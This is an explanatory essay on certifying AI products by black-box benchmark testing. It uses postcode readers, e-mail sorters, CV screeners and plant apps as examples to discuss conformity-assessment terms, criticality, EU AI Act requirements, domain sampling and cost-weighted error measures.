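# Certifying AI products by black-box benchmark tests

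## Conformity assessment, black-box testing and benchmarks

Black-box benchmark testing checks whether an AI product meets a requirement. A tester runs the product on inputs with known correct answers, scores the outputs, and compares the score with a limit set in advance. The tester does not look inside the software or use explanation tools, which report why a model gave a particular output. If the product stays within the limit, an independent body can certify that it does.

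Software that reads handwritten postcodes for a parcel company might be required to misread no more than 2 in 100. A tester collects 2,000 parcel labels, runs them through the software and counts 24 errors, or 1.2 percent. This measures the error rate on those labels, but whoever relies on the certificate cares about next month's parcels. The hard question in this field is when passing a test justifies stating that the product conforms.

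### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Certifiers of ordinary goods settled most of the terms long ago. The terms come from standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", and it can be as exact as a maximum error rate or as loose as "safe to use". The object of the assessment can be a product, process, service, person or organisation. Showing that a product does not meet its requirement also counts as conformity assessment.

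The standard does not define "conformity" itself, which is understandable because a product can conform only to a written requirement. No one can assess the claim "the postcode reader works well" until someone writes down what working well requires.

In conformity assessment, testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. ISO gives the blood test as an everyday example. A laboratory can report a test result such as "24 of 2,000 labels misread" without judging whether 24 is too many. In an inspection, by contrast, an inspector examines the object and determines whether it conforms to the requirements, using professional judgement where a requirement is general. Fire extinguishers, for example, need regular inspection.

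An audit is broader. The auditor gathers relevant information about the object, which may include test results, and objectively evaluates how far the object meets the requirements. Those requirements must exist before the audit starts. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), for example, counts an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica as an audit. The analysis found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to predict reoffending. An audit by benchmark is an audit in the stricter sense, because the limit is set before the evidence is gathered.

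Certification, which comes after all this, is an independent body's statement, based on a decision, that the object has been shown to meet the requirements. When the provider makes such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. ISO/IEC notes that either statement conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, so the term "accreditation" applies to assessors, not to AI products. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, lists ISO/IEC 17025 as the standard for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17065 for product certifiers and 17011 for accreditation bodies. ISO writes such standards but does not issue certifications.

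### Who assesses, and what the result is worth to others

The provider can assess its own product, which ISO/IEC calls first-party assessment. The term still applies if the provider hires an outside consultant and controls the work. The provider knows the product best and can test it most often, but it also profits from a pass. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because firms conduct them differently and rarely share the results. Outsiders must therefore judge a provider's declaration mainly by the provider's reputation and any evidence that comes with it.

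Assessment by a buyer is called second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also includes assessment by consumer organisations and by regulators who enforce consumer protection law, because they act for users. A parcel company that tests the postcode reader on its own labels gets evidence that fits its case very well. That evidence is much less useful to a company in another country whose customers write their sevens differently.

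In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Such assessment matters most to people who cannot check the product themselves. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) make this case for language software in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*. They argue that users have no practical way to verify whether a recruiting tool is fair, and that a certificate can narrow the gap between what users and the provider know.

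An independent certifier can still be paid, though. Freiberger and Buchmann adopt a definition under which a third-party auditor has no contractual relationship with the organisation under audit. ISO/IEC's definition is looser: it requires freedom from the provider's control or authority, but refers to the certifier's "client". Readers of a certificate therefore still have reason to ask who paid for it and whether an accreditation body has examined the certifier.

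### Three kinds of access

An assessor's access to a product determines what they can find out about it. With black-box access, the assessor can only choose inputs and see outputs, so the evidence is a record of behaviour, such as the 24 misread labels.

With white-box access, an assessor can inspect a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its internal activity as it handles an input. The assessor can also delete an artificial neuron or alter a weight and see how the model's errors change. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) reviews several techniques that work this way.

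Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider made the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results. If the postcode reader's training records contained half of the 2,000 test labels, an assessor with those records would reject the result, while one with only black-box access would see an excellent score.

The kind of access is separate from who does the assessing. A provider can run a black-box test on its own model, and an independent body may see the weights. How much access an assessor needs is disputed. The EU AI Act, in the early 2024 text that CEN-CENELEC quotes, allows all three kinds, with access to the model's parameters only as a last resort.

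### Benchmarks in research and in an audit

A benchmark is a set of test inputs with a scoring rule. For an audit it also needs a pass mark, the minimum performance or maximum error rate that the requirement allows. Machine learning researchers have used benchmarks for decades, such as the familiar MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects).

Researchers use these collections to compare methods. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, explain that a fixed public benchmark gives everyone the same artificial environment, often with the same training data too, so that a difference in score points to a difference in architecture or training algorithm. An audit has another object. It judges one trained model that somebody wants to sell, and how the developer arrived at it hardly matters. The developer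 may pick training examples by hand or use any trick that improves the product, which would spoil a scientific comparison. (Theirs is a position paper, and Doms works for the certification company TÜV Austria, so the enthusiasm for certification tests is no surprise. The distinction stands without it.)

Comparing methods and certifying a product put different demands on the test set. Suppose method A reads 97 percent of the digits in a public collection correctly and method B reads 95 percent. A researcher can conclude that A is probably the better method, even if the digits are neater than anything on a real parcel, as long as the untidiness of real labels reduces the accuracy of both about equally. An auditor who has to decide whether the error rate on parcels is below 2 percent learns almost nothing from the same figures. The auditor needs an accurate estimate of that error rate, which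 requires test inputs that resemble the ones the product will process.

A ranking also does not show which models are good enough for the job, since all of them may be, or none.

An audit also has to test the specific trained model that buyers get. Training involves chance, and Panichella and Liem point out that repeating it on the same data can produce models with different weights and different outputs. A researcher can train the same architecture several times and report the average score, but buyers get only one of those models.

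### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Testers cannot try every input, even with conventional software, and certifiers have long taken this seriously. According to CEN-CENELEC, independent assessors under the EU's former medical device directives expected any manufacturer of software devices to submit its full quality assurance system for assessment, because checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. Where testers do rely on tests, two assumptions help them use only a modest number of cases.

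One assumption behind black-box testing is uniformity, which means that a single case can stand for a whole class of similar cases. For example, a program might calculate postage and add a surcharge above 20 kilograms. Parcels of 25 and 28 kilograms go through the same line of code, so if the program gets one right, it will almost certainly get the other right. The tester therefore sorts the possible inputs into classes and tests only a few from each, plus some values close to 20 kilograms.

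When a postcode reader learns from examples, the way it handles sevens with a crossbar is spread over many weights that also determine the rest of its behaviour, rather than written in a specific line of code. Nessler and colleagues point out that such a model may therefore handle three or four inputs correctly and still fail on another that lies among them. They compare it to a knife that was trained on some apples and vegetables and then fails on one particular variety of apple. The model can treat inputs differently even when people would put them in the same class.

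Test results predict a model's behaviour on similar inputs to varying degrees. Trained models mostly treat similar inputs similarly, or they would be useless. Nessler and colleagues exempt simple models with two or three parameters, whose behaviour is usually predictable. If a model with millions of parameters reads ten crossed sevens correctly, a tester has some reason to expect it to read an eleventh correctly, but cannot point to a line of code that shows it will.

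The other assumption, about the programmer, is the competent programmer hypothesis. As Panichella and Liem quote it, competent programmers "tend to develop programs close to the correct version". The hypothesis implies that their mistakes are small slips, such as a wrong sign or a "less than" where "less than or equal" belongs, rather than faults that appear only for one unusual combination of inputs, such as parcels to Leeds on Tuesdays in a postage program. Mutation testing, which measures how good a set of tests is, depends on this hypothesis. The tester plants small faults in a working program, one at a time, and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests catch. A companion hypothesis holds that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch a large share of the complicated ones.

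Panichella and Liem argue that none of this applies straightforwardly to machine learning. A data scientist writes the code that starts the training, but an automatic optimisation procedure produces the model, so it is unclear who the programmer is, let alone how competent. The mistakes people make are often not small slips in code. If someone collects a biased set of training examples, the bias does not show in any single example or line of code. "Close to the correct version" is also hard to define. Developers do not want a perfect fit to the training data, since that is a sign of memorising, and a perfect score on fresh test data would still not prove that the model behaves as people intend. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often trained models fail in ways that a programmer's code would not. But a tester who relies on the hypothesis needs a reason to think it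 holds for an optimiser, and at present there isn't a good one.

So a few well-chosen cases, which might be enough to test postage software, provide little evidence about a trained model. Nessler and colleagues would replace them with random sampling, much as in a drug trial. The tester draws independent cases at random from the situations in which the product will be used, counts successes and failures, and uses the failure rate to estimate future performance. This requires neither assumption about the program, but the sample must represent later use, and no information about the test cases may have reached the developers or the training process. The result is an estimate of how often the product will fail, and doesn't guarantee that any particular label is correct.

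Panichella and Liem reach a fairly similar conclusion by a different argument. Developers of conventional software revise their code gradually, whereas machine learning developers tend to replace the whole model, as though a new team had rewritten the program from scratch. Panichella and Liem suggest that in such cases black-box testing may make more sense than methods that depend on the code.

### The audit as a chain of steps

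An audit by benchmark runs from the product to the certificate in six steps. For the postcode reader they look like this:

1. The product: the auditor records which version of the software is under assessment. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, point out that some AI systems go on learning after release, and for those a recorded version soon stops matching the one in use.
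2. The requirement: the reader may misread at most 2 percent of handwritten postcodes on domestic parcels.
3. The test set: someone draws labels from the application domain, meaning the range of situations in which the reader is meant to work, and establishes the right answer for each.
4. The run: the tester feeds in the labels, collects the outputs and applies the scoring rule.
5. The decision: a reviewer considers whether the labels were suitable and the procedure sound, and then concludes that the evidence does or does not demonstrate that the reader meets the requirement.
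6. The certificate: if it does, an independent body issues a statement of conformity that identifies the product and the requirement.

A certificate makes a broader claim than the test run behind it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of guidelines for certification schemes, states that a test result applies only to the items the laboratory tested, while a statement of conformity can cover the entire object of assessment. With kettles, the certificate extends the result from the few tested to all the others from the same production line. Copies of a locked piece of software are identical, so extending a result from one copy to the rest requires little inference. Much more is needed to extend it from the 2,000 labels in the test to every label the reader will ever be given, and the reviewer in step 5 has to decide whether the evidence supports that.

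## Which products are uncritical enough for a black-box test

A reviewer who tests a postcode reader on 2,000 labels and extends the result to all future parcels may be wrong. Such an error matters little here, because someone at the wrong depot reroutes the parcel, but it matters a great deal with other products. How much evidence a reviewer should ask for therefore depends on the product's criticality: how severe the harm from a wrong output would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether anyone would notice it.

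The argument for settling for a black-box test when criticality is low has three premises:

1. Errors are cheap and reversible, and somebody notices them.
2. The tolerable error rate is high enough to measure with a sample that a tester can afford.
3. Access to the model's internals or the provider's records would cost more than it saves.

If all three are true, a mistaken certificate does little damage and users soon discover the mistake, while a deeper assessment wastes money. The computer scientist Jörn Müller-Quade argues similarly in an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI. He says that a wrong music suggestion is "certainly no drama", and that assessors should reserve certification for more critical systems because it can be complex and slow.

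Müller-Quade concludes that music software needs no certificate at all, which weakens the case for black-box certificates for harmless products. The usual reason to test such products anyway is quality. A company that buys an e-mail sorter for 5,000 employees wants to know that it works, even if nobody gets hurt when it doesn't.

### Cheap, reversible and noticed

An e-mail sorter can make both minor and serious errors. If it files a newsletter under "work", the user loses a few seconds moving it back. Advertising that slips into the inbox is also a minor error, and the user sees it at once. But a genuine message in the spam folder can go unread for weeks, and if it was a job offer with a deadline, the user cannot undo the loss. A single error rate for the product does not distinguish between these cases.

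Users who notice a product's errors provide a second test after release. They complain, switch the function off or buy something else, so a mistaken certificate does not last long. When nobody notices the errors, the test before release is the only check, so it has to be much better.

Errors in product recommendations also do little harm to shoppers. A shopper scrolls past an ugly lamp and loses little by never seeing the better one that the system left out. But the maker of the better lamp may lose a lot, and is even less likely to notice the omission. An assessor who considers only harm to users will overlook people like the maker.

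CV screening software ranks job applications so that recruiters need to read only the top ones. A suitable applicant whom it ranks low loses a chance at a job, and the job is filled before anyone could object. The applicant gets a standard rejection and cannot tell whether the software made a mistake. The employer cannot tell either, because it never meets the people it turned down. Recruiters see only the opposite error, when a weak candidate turns up for an interview.

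How much harm a plant-identification app's mistake causes depends on what the user does with the answer. A walker who learns the wrong name for a flower is hardly worse off, but someone who photographs leaves in order to cook them could be poisoned. Wild garlic, which people gather in spring, has leaves much like those of lily of the valley and autumn crocus, which are both poisonous. This user may well notice the error only after eating the leaves.

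### An error rate high enough to measure

An app that misnames 5 percent of plants may be good enough for a walker, and a tester can check that error rate with hundreds or thousands of photographs. For a forager, a tolerable rate of mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one might be 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of test cases, so a tester with 2,000 photographs cannot do it, however good the app is.

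A plant-identification app that passes a test of its overall error rate may still be unsafe for foragers. Suppose poisonous look-alikes make up 0.5 percent of the test photographs and the test allows 5 percent errors. The app could misname every look-alike, get 4 percent of the other plants wrong, and still pass with an overall error rate of about 4.5 percent.

Someone also chooses what error rate to tolerate. An employer with plenty of applicants might accept software that overlooks one good candidate in ten, though the applicants never agreed to this. A tester could measure that rate quite easily, provided people agree on who the good candidates are. A high tolerable error rate is still not evidence that a product is uncritical, since whoever set it may not bear the consequences of the errors.

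### What deeper access would cost

A deeper assessment is worth its extra cost C if N × d × h is greater than C, where N is the number of times people use the product while the certificate is valid, d is how much the assessment would reduce the error rate, and h is the average harm per error.

Suppose an e-mail sorter handles a billion messages, and examining the provider's records would lead to a fix that prevents one misfiling per 10,000 messages. The fix would prevent 100,000 misfilings, and if each wastes 10 cents' worth of somebody's time, it is worth €10,000. If examining the records costs an extra €50,000, the assessor should not do it. For a CV screener that ranks 200,000 applications, a fix that prevents one wrongful rejection per 1,000 applications would spare 200 people. If their average loss is €5,000, the fix is worth €1 million.

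These figures are made up, and in practice d is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows what a deeper look would find before doing it. The provider also normally pays C while other people suffer h, so a provider that counts only its own costs will nearly always find that a black-box test is enough.

However, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel observe in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (2020), a white paper for the German platform, that makers of conventional software sometimes give up on improving a product because recertifying it would be too expensive. They also worry that certification could create barriers for start-ups.

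But the cost of "deeper access" varies widely. Examining a model's weights takes specialists, while asking the provider where its training data came from may take an afternoon. For an e-mail sorter, cost is a convincing reason not to inspect the weights, but a weak reason not to ask for documents the provider already has.

### How a harmless function becomes critical

An e-mail sorter that is harmless in a private inbox becomes dangerous when a doctor's surgery uses it to decide which patients' messages staff read that day, even though its function and perhaps every line of its code are the same. Heesen and colleagues write in a second white paper, *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (2021), that the same system can be unproblematic in one context and highly critical in another. A certificate that names only the software and not its use therefore cannot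 rest on the claim that the software is uncritical.

Scale can have the same effect without any change of use. Suppose ten million people use the sorter and each receives 20 genuine messages a day. If 1 in 1,000 lands in the spam folder, the sorter hides 200,000 messages a day. If 1 in 10,000 of those is important, 20 people a day miss a court date, a diagnosis or a job. The 2021 paper *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts* proposes in its English summary that the EU consider how often people use a system as well as how many use it.

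A widely used product also repeats its errors. If ten employers use the same screening software and it misjudges an applicant, all ten may reject that person, whereas ten recruiters who read the same CV will make different mistakes, which gives the applicant ten chances.

The platform's experts assess a product's criticality by the harm it could do to human life and other legally protected interests, such as privacy, fairness or the environment, and by how much room the people affected have to act for themselves. That room depends on whether they can opt out, whether they can change the settings and know enough to do so, and whether they could use another product. A shopper can ignore recommendations or go to another shop, but a job applicant can't ask to have a different program read the CV. Shoppers also differ in how much room they have. For example, a recommender that has learned that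 a customer buys a lot of wine may go on suggesting it after the customer has stopped drinking.

Heesen and colleagues warn against treating these dimensions as a formula. A danger to life weighs heavily even when people have many ways to intervene. By that reasoning, an assessor should not class the plant app as uncritical just because the forager could check the plant in a book.

Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows how easy it is to misjudge what makes a product critical. The robot acts on its own while its owner is out, but this is mostly not a concern. It becomes more critical if it collects data about the household and sends them to the manufacturer. A benchmark that scores how clean the floor is would not detect this.

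Heesen and colleagues, who advocate the concept of criticality, concede that it greatly simplifies a complex matter and that people often cannot foresee the harm an AI system will do. They therefore want to combine assessment before release with measures that work afterwards, such as quick, easy complaint procedures. This fits the premise about noticed errors, because a black-box test is easier to justify when people who spot an error can report it.

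### Criticality levels and the depth of testing

The 2020 white paper turns criticality into a scale on which the state becomes more involved as the stakes rise. Slightly condensed, it looks like this:

| Criticality | Who assesses | What the state requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Nobody, the manufacturer or a third party | Nothing | Spam filters, plagiarism detection |
| Low | The manufacturer | A self-declaration, a commitment to its own criteria, or a check between provider and user | |
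| Medium | An accredited third party | Assessment against criteria that companies have agreed on or, one level up, against standards | Allocation of university places |
| Higher | A public authority | Assessment against standards | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| High | Public authorities or bodies they appoint | Official approval before use | Self-driving cars |
| Highest | The state | A restriction or ban | Remote biometric identification |

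Where plagiarism detection belongs on the scale is debatable, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how a university uses the software. A lecturer who only uses it to choose which essays to read closely loses ten minutes, but a student can lose a degree if the university treats a high score as proof. The scale also lacks thresholds between its levels. Heesen and colleagues say that setting them requires studies of many cases and a public debate about which risks are tolerable. The scale is therefore a proposal for how to think about the matter, and assessors cannot yet use it to decide where a given product belongs.

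The depth of testing should rise along the same scale, but the white paper supports black-box benchmarks less than one might expect. According to the white paper, documentation can be enough where criticality is low, and independent tests become necessary as criticality and autonomy increase. The proportionality argument reverses this order, with a test of outputs as the lighter option and a review of documents as the heavier one. Both orders make sense, because reading documents is less work for an assessor than building a good test set, but only the test measures what the product does.

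Even the least demanding certification in the white paper covers more than outputs. Assessors should check the components as well as the whole system, because components that are safe on their own can interact badly. The provider must also document, for example, data quality and system architecture. For the whole system, assessors must at least check the result it produces. The white paper mentions benchmarks as a possibly sufficient test only for recertification, for example of a system that keeps learning after release, and there it refers to benchmarks supplied by the manufacturer. Someone who wants to certify a new product by benchmark alone can use the German experts' principle of proportionality, but needs a separate argument for the benchmark.

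### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also regulates AI according to its use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems, the next level, can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and must undergo a conformity assessment. A third group mainly has to meet transparency requirements, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no rules for the rest. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited to no risk.

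The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. E-mail sorters, shopping recommendations and plant apps would normally fall into the lower-risk groups. Scale also matters under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to carry out risk assessments and undergo audits, and these cover AI systems that form part of the platform.

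A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment, education and credit scoring, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs third-party assessment under EU product law. The boundary has always been hard to find. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) sorted German AI products by the 2021 draft with the help of experts in computer science and law, and still concluded that the wording needed to be more concrete.

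*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows one of the vague terms, "safety component". An AI system now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not count, even inside a regulated product.

This makes the law more predictable, but it ties the classification to the provider's declared purpose. A company that sells its plant app to nature lovers has not built a safety component, even if some users rely on it to choose plants to cook. A certifier who assumes that any product outside the Act's high-risk category is uncritical will therefore misjudge the plant app.

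Even in an area listed in Annex III, a system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that judgement and must document it before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. A program that only converts CVs to a uniform layout might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly would not, since the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

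#### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 of the 2024 Act provides two main procedures for high-risk systems. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then declares conformity. In the other procedure, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) examines the quality management system and the documentation.

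Nearly all systems in Annex III, including CV screening, are assessed through internal control. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and must otherwise use a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. The European Union clarifies in the 2026 regulation that this procedure does not always require a notified body, because some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead.

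Requirements and independent checks increase together on the German scale, but the Act separates them. Under the Act, a CV screener has to meet many more requirements than an e-mail sorter, on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. No outsider has to confirm that it does, so an employer who wants an independent opinion must ask for one.

#### Dates and missing standards

None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment postponed both dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the deferred uses include employment, so the Act does not require the provider of a CV screener to carry out a conformity assessment until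 December 2027.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference is in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 one standard had come out, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development.

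The existing standard covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work. It does not specify how to build a benchmark or where to set a pass mark, so a certifier who tests products today has to take both from elsewhere.

A non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies write these standards, which can have far-reaching effects, and that the Commission does too little to keep the process open and accountable. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it.

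The Ombudsman nevertheless suggested improvements, and two days later the office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can decline these suggestions. They would matter more if a later standard set test methods or error limits, because a committee's view of tolerable error would then affect people who had no part in the discussion.

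### Certificates that no law requires

Most products that suit a black-box test therefore face no mandatory conformity assessment under the Act, now or after 2028. A benchmark certificate for them matters only because a buyer or provider wants it. A parcel company can write the 2 percent limit and the test procedure into its purchase contract and refuse to pay if the postcode reader fails. A city that buys an e-mail sorter can ask bidders for a certificate. A provider may also volunteer for a test because a pass helps to sell the product.

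Heesen and colleagues see some value in voluntary labels, which can guide buyers and reward careful manufacturers. But they warn that too many labels confuse people until none of them means much, and that a label is worth little unless the law allows effective sanctions against companies that misuse it.

Buyers may confuse such a certificate with CE marking, the letters on toys, kettles and medical devices. With CE marking, a manufacturer declares on its own responsibility that a product meets the EU laws that require the marking. High-risk AI systems will need it once the obligations for them apply. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number may appear beside the letters, but after internal control only the provider vouches for the marking. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Heesen and colleagues, for example, cite "CE certification" in medicine as a certification that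 the law requires.

An independent body issues a benchmark certificate to confirm that a product met a particular limit in a particular test. Passing does not entitle the provider of a plant app to use the CE marking, which EU law reserves for products legally required to carry it. The app might come to carry the marking under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The marking would then concern cybersecurity, not how reliably the app identifies poisonous plants such as autumn crocus.

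## Turning an intended use into a testable requirement

The limit behind such a certificate must be stated so that a test can refute it, which is seldom true of sales claims. The American company Workado claimed that its detector for AI-written text had "over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text", according to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado had trained the model only to classify academic writing, and that the model was just 53 percent accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text.

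Nobody can draw a random sample from "all types of text", so anyone checking the claim would have had to choose which texts to test. The claim might have held for essays but failed for blog posts. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. To gather that evidence, the company will have to decide which texts its percentage refers to.

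Suppose a provider advertises software that "sends 95 percent of customer e-mails to the right department". A retailer that wants to buy it turns this claim into a limit of 5 percent misrouted e-mails. They still have to agree on which e-mails the limit covers, when an e-mail counts as misrouted, whether some mistakes matter more than others, and why the limit should be 5 percent and not 2 or 10.

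### The application domain as a sampling procedure

Nessler and colleagues propose describing the application domain as a procedure by which someone could, at least in theory, gather random cases one at a time, so that the draws cover every situation in which the product is meant to work. They concede that nobody can write down a mathematical probability distribution for a realistic application, so they accept a description in words, provided that people who know the field but did not develop the product all understand it in the same way. The description must include technical conditions that could affect the result, such as camera resolution or the type of X-ray machine.

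Recital 74 of the EU AI Act calls for a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends. Nessler and colleagues use the knife from their earlier comparison to explain why this is too vague. The knife's intended purpose is cutting vegetables, but a tester cannot draw a random case from that description. They would instead ask how likely the knife is to fail on a vegetable while somebody prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The same knife would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen or in China. For the same reason, they consider "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data until someone has defined what the data should represent.

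They were criticising a 2023 draft, and the Act's full definition of intended purpose does include the context and conditions of use. A conscientious provider could therefore describe a precise domain, but a provider can also write only "routing customer e-mails".

The mix of cases matters as much as the boundary of the domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of software that tells dogs from cats, sold in Germany with a promise of 90 percent accuracy. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent, while one who picks 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86 percent. The first tester passes the product and the second fails it, though both scored it correctly. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the relevant accuracy for German customers is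 4/7 × 95 + 3/7 × 85, or 90.7 percent.

Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of the domain and using the result as a requirements document. This helps when testers have no stock of real cases to draw from, as with obstacles in front of a driverless train. But the probabilities are estimates, and if they are wrong, a larger sample will not correct the measured error rate.

The retailer has an easier job, because the cases arrive in its mailbox every day. It could specify the domain like this:

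| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| One case | One e-mail, as it leaves the retailer's spam filter |
| Source | The customer service mailbox of the German online shop |
| Period | A full year, with the same chance for every message |
| Languages | German and English |
| Message types | New enquiries and replies, including messages with several requests |
| Exclusions | Other languages, automatic replies, and e-mails with no text of their own, such as a bare photo |
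| Departments | Delivery, returns, billing, product advice, product safety |

To draw a case, someone picks a message at random from the year's mail, and picks again if it falls under an exclusion. The period has to be a full year because January brings many returns that a sample from June would miss. If each e-mail is one case, an angry customer who writes six times counts six times, which is right for estimating the staff's workload but not for estimating how many customers have a bad experience.

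If the provider wants a single certificate for all 200 retailers that use its router, the tester must also choose how to sample messages across retailers. Drawing a retailer first and then one of its messages gives a small toy shop as much weight as a department store chain, while drawing from all the retailers' messages at once lets the chain dominate because it receives more of them. Either method is defensible, but they will produce different error rates, so the certificate has to state which one the tester used.

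Exclusions deserve suspicion because they can turn a fail into a pass without any change to the software. Suppose the router misroutes 6 percent of messages overall, but 24 percent of those that contain several requests, which make up a tenth of the mail. If the provider persuades the retailer to exclude these messages, the measured error rate falls to 4 percent, but customers will still send them. A sensible rule is to exclude a type of message only if someone can recognise it before the router handles it and send it elsewhere. Polish e-mails, for example, can go to a colleague who reads Polish.

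### When an e-mail counts as misrouted

The right answer for a router is not always obvious, because many messages belong to more than one department. A customer may want to return a lamp and also query an invoice. The retailer could accept any department that is responsible for at least one of the requests, but a message that reports a dangerous product, such as an overheating charger, should always go to product safety.

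The router may also pass a message to a person instead of deciding where to send it. Without a limit on these handovers, a router that passed on every difficult message would never fail. The retailer therefore allows handovers for at most 3 percent of messages and counts any beyond that as misrouted.

Speed could also be part of the definition. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that the Act does not define accuracy. The European Commission's request for technical standards describes it broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed. Schnurr would choose the criteria by the risks, so speed matters only where slowness can do harm. A billing question can wait an hour, but the retailer might count a report of a dangerous product as an error if delivery takes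 more than ten minutes.

### Choosing a measure

With errors defined, the parties can choose how to add them up. In the formulas below, a "positive" is a case the AI product is supposed to pick out, here a report of a dangerous product, and π is the share of positives among all cases.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Error rate (1 − accuracy) | wrong outputs / all cases |
| Miss rate | missed positives / all positives |
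| False-alarm rate | false alarms / all negatives |
| Expected cost per case | π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm |
| Worst-group error rate | highest error rate in any group that the requirement names |

Accuracy is the usual measure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability). They also show that accuracy is a special case of expected cost that treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, using accuracy would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal systems accept.

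Unequal costs can reverse a ranking. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a weighted accuracy:

WA = (w × TP + (1 − w) × TN) / (w × P + (1 − w) × N)

P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives, TP and TN are how many of each the product gets right, and w is the penalty for a miss divided by the sum of the penalties for a miss and a false alarm. In the paper's example, 20 of 100 cases are positive and the penalty for a miss is nine times that for a false alarm, so w is 0.9. One classifier calls everything negative and has an accuracy of 80 percent. The other gets 15 of the 20 positives and 50 of the 80 negatives right, for an accuracy of 65 percent. Plain accuracy therefore ranks the first classifier higher even though it finds no positives, while weighted accuracy ranks the second higher, at about 71 percent against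 just over 30 percent.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a miss costs. Often a rough idea is enough. Suppose two routers handle the same 10,000 messages, 100 of which report dangerous products:

| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger reports sent elsewhere | 40 | 5 |
| Other messages sent to product safety | 20 | 150 |
| Other messages sent to another wrong department | 240 | 245 |
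| Total misrouted | 300 (3%) | 400 (4%) |

Both products meet the 5 percent limit, and A has the lower error rate. But A mislays 35 more danger reports than B and makes 135 fewer other errors, so B is the better product if mislaying a danger report is more than about four times as bad as any other error. The retailer doesn't need to know the exact ratio, because B is better whether it is 50 or 500.

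B's false-alarm rate is just 1.5 percent, but only 95 of the 245 messages it sends the safety team report a danger. If the team starts skimming its mail as a result, B's low miss rate is less useful than it seems.

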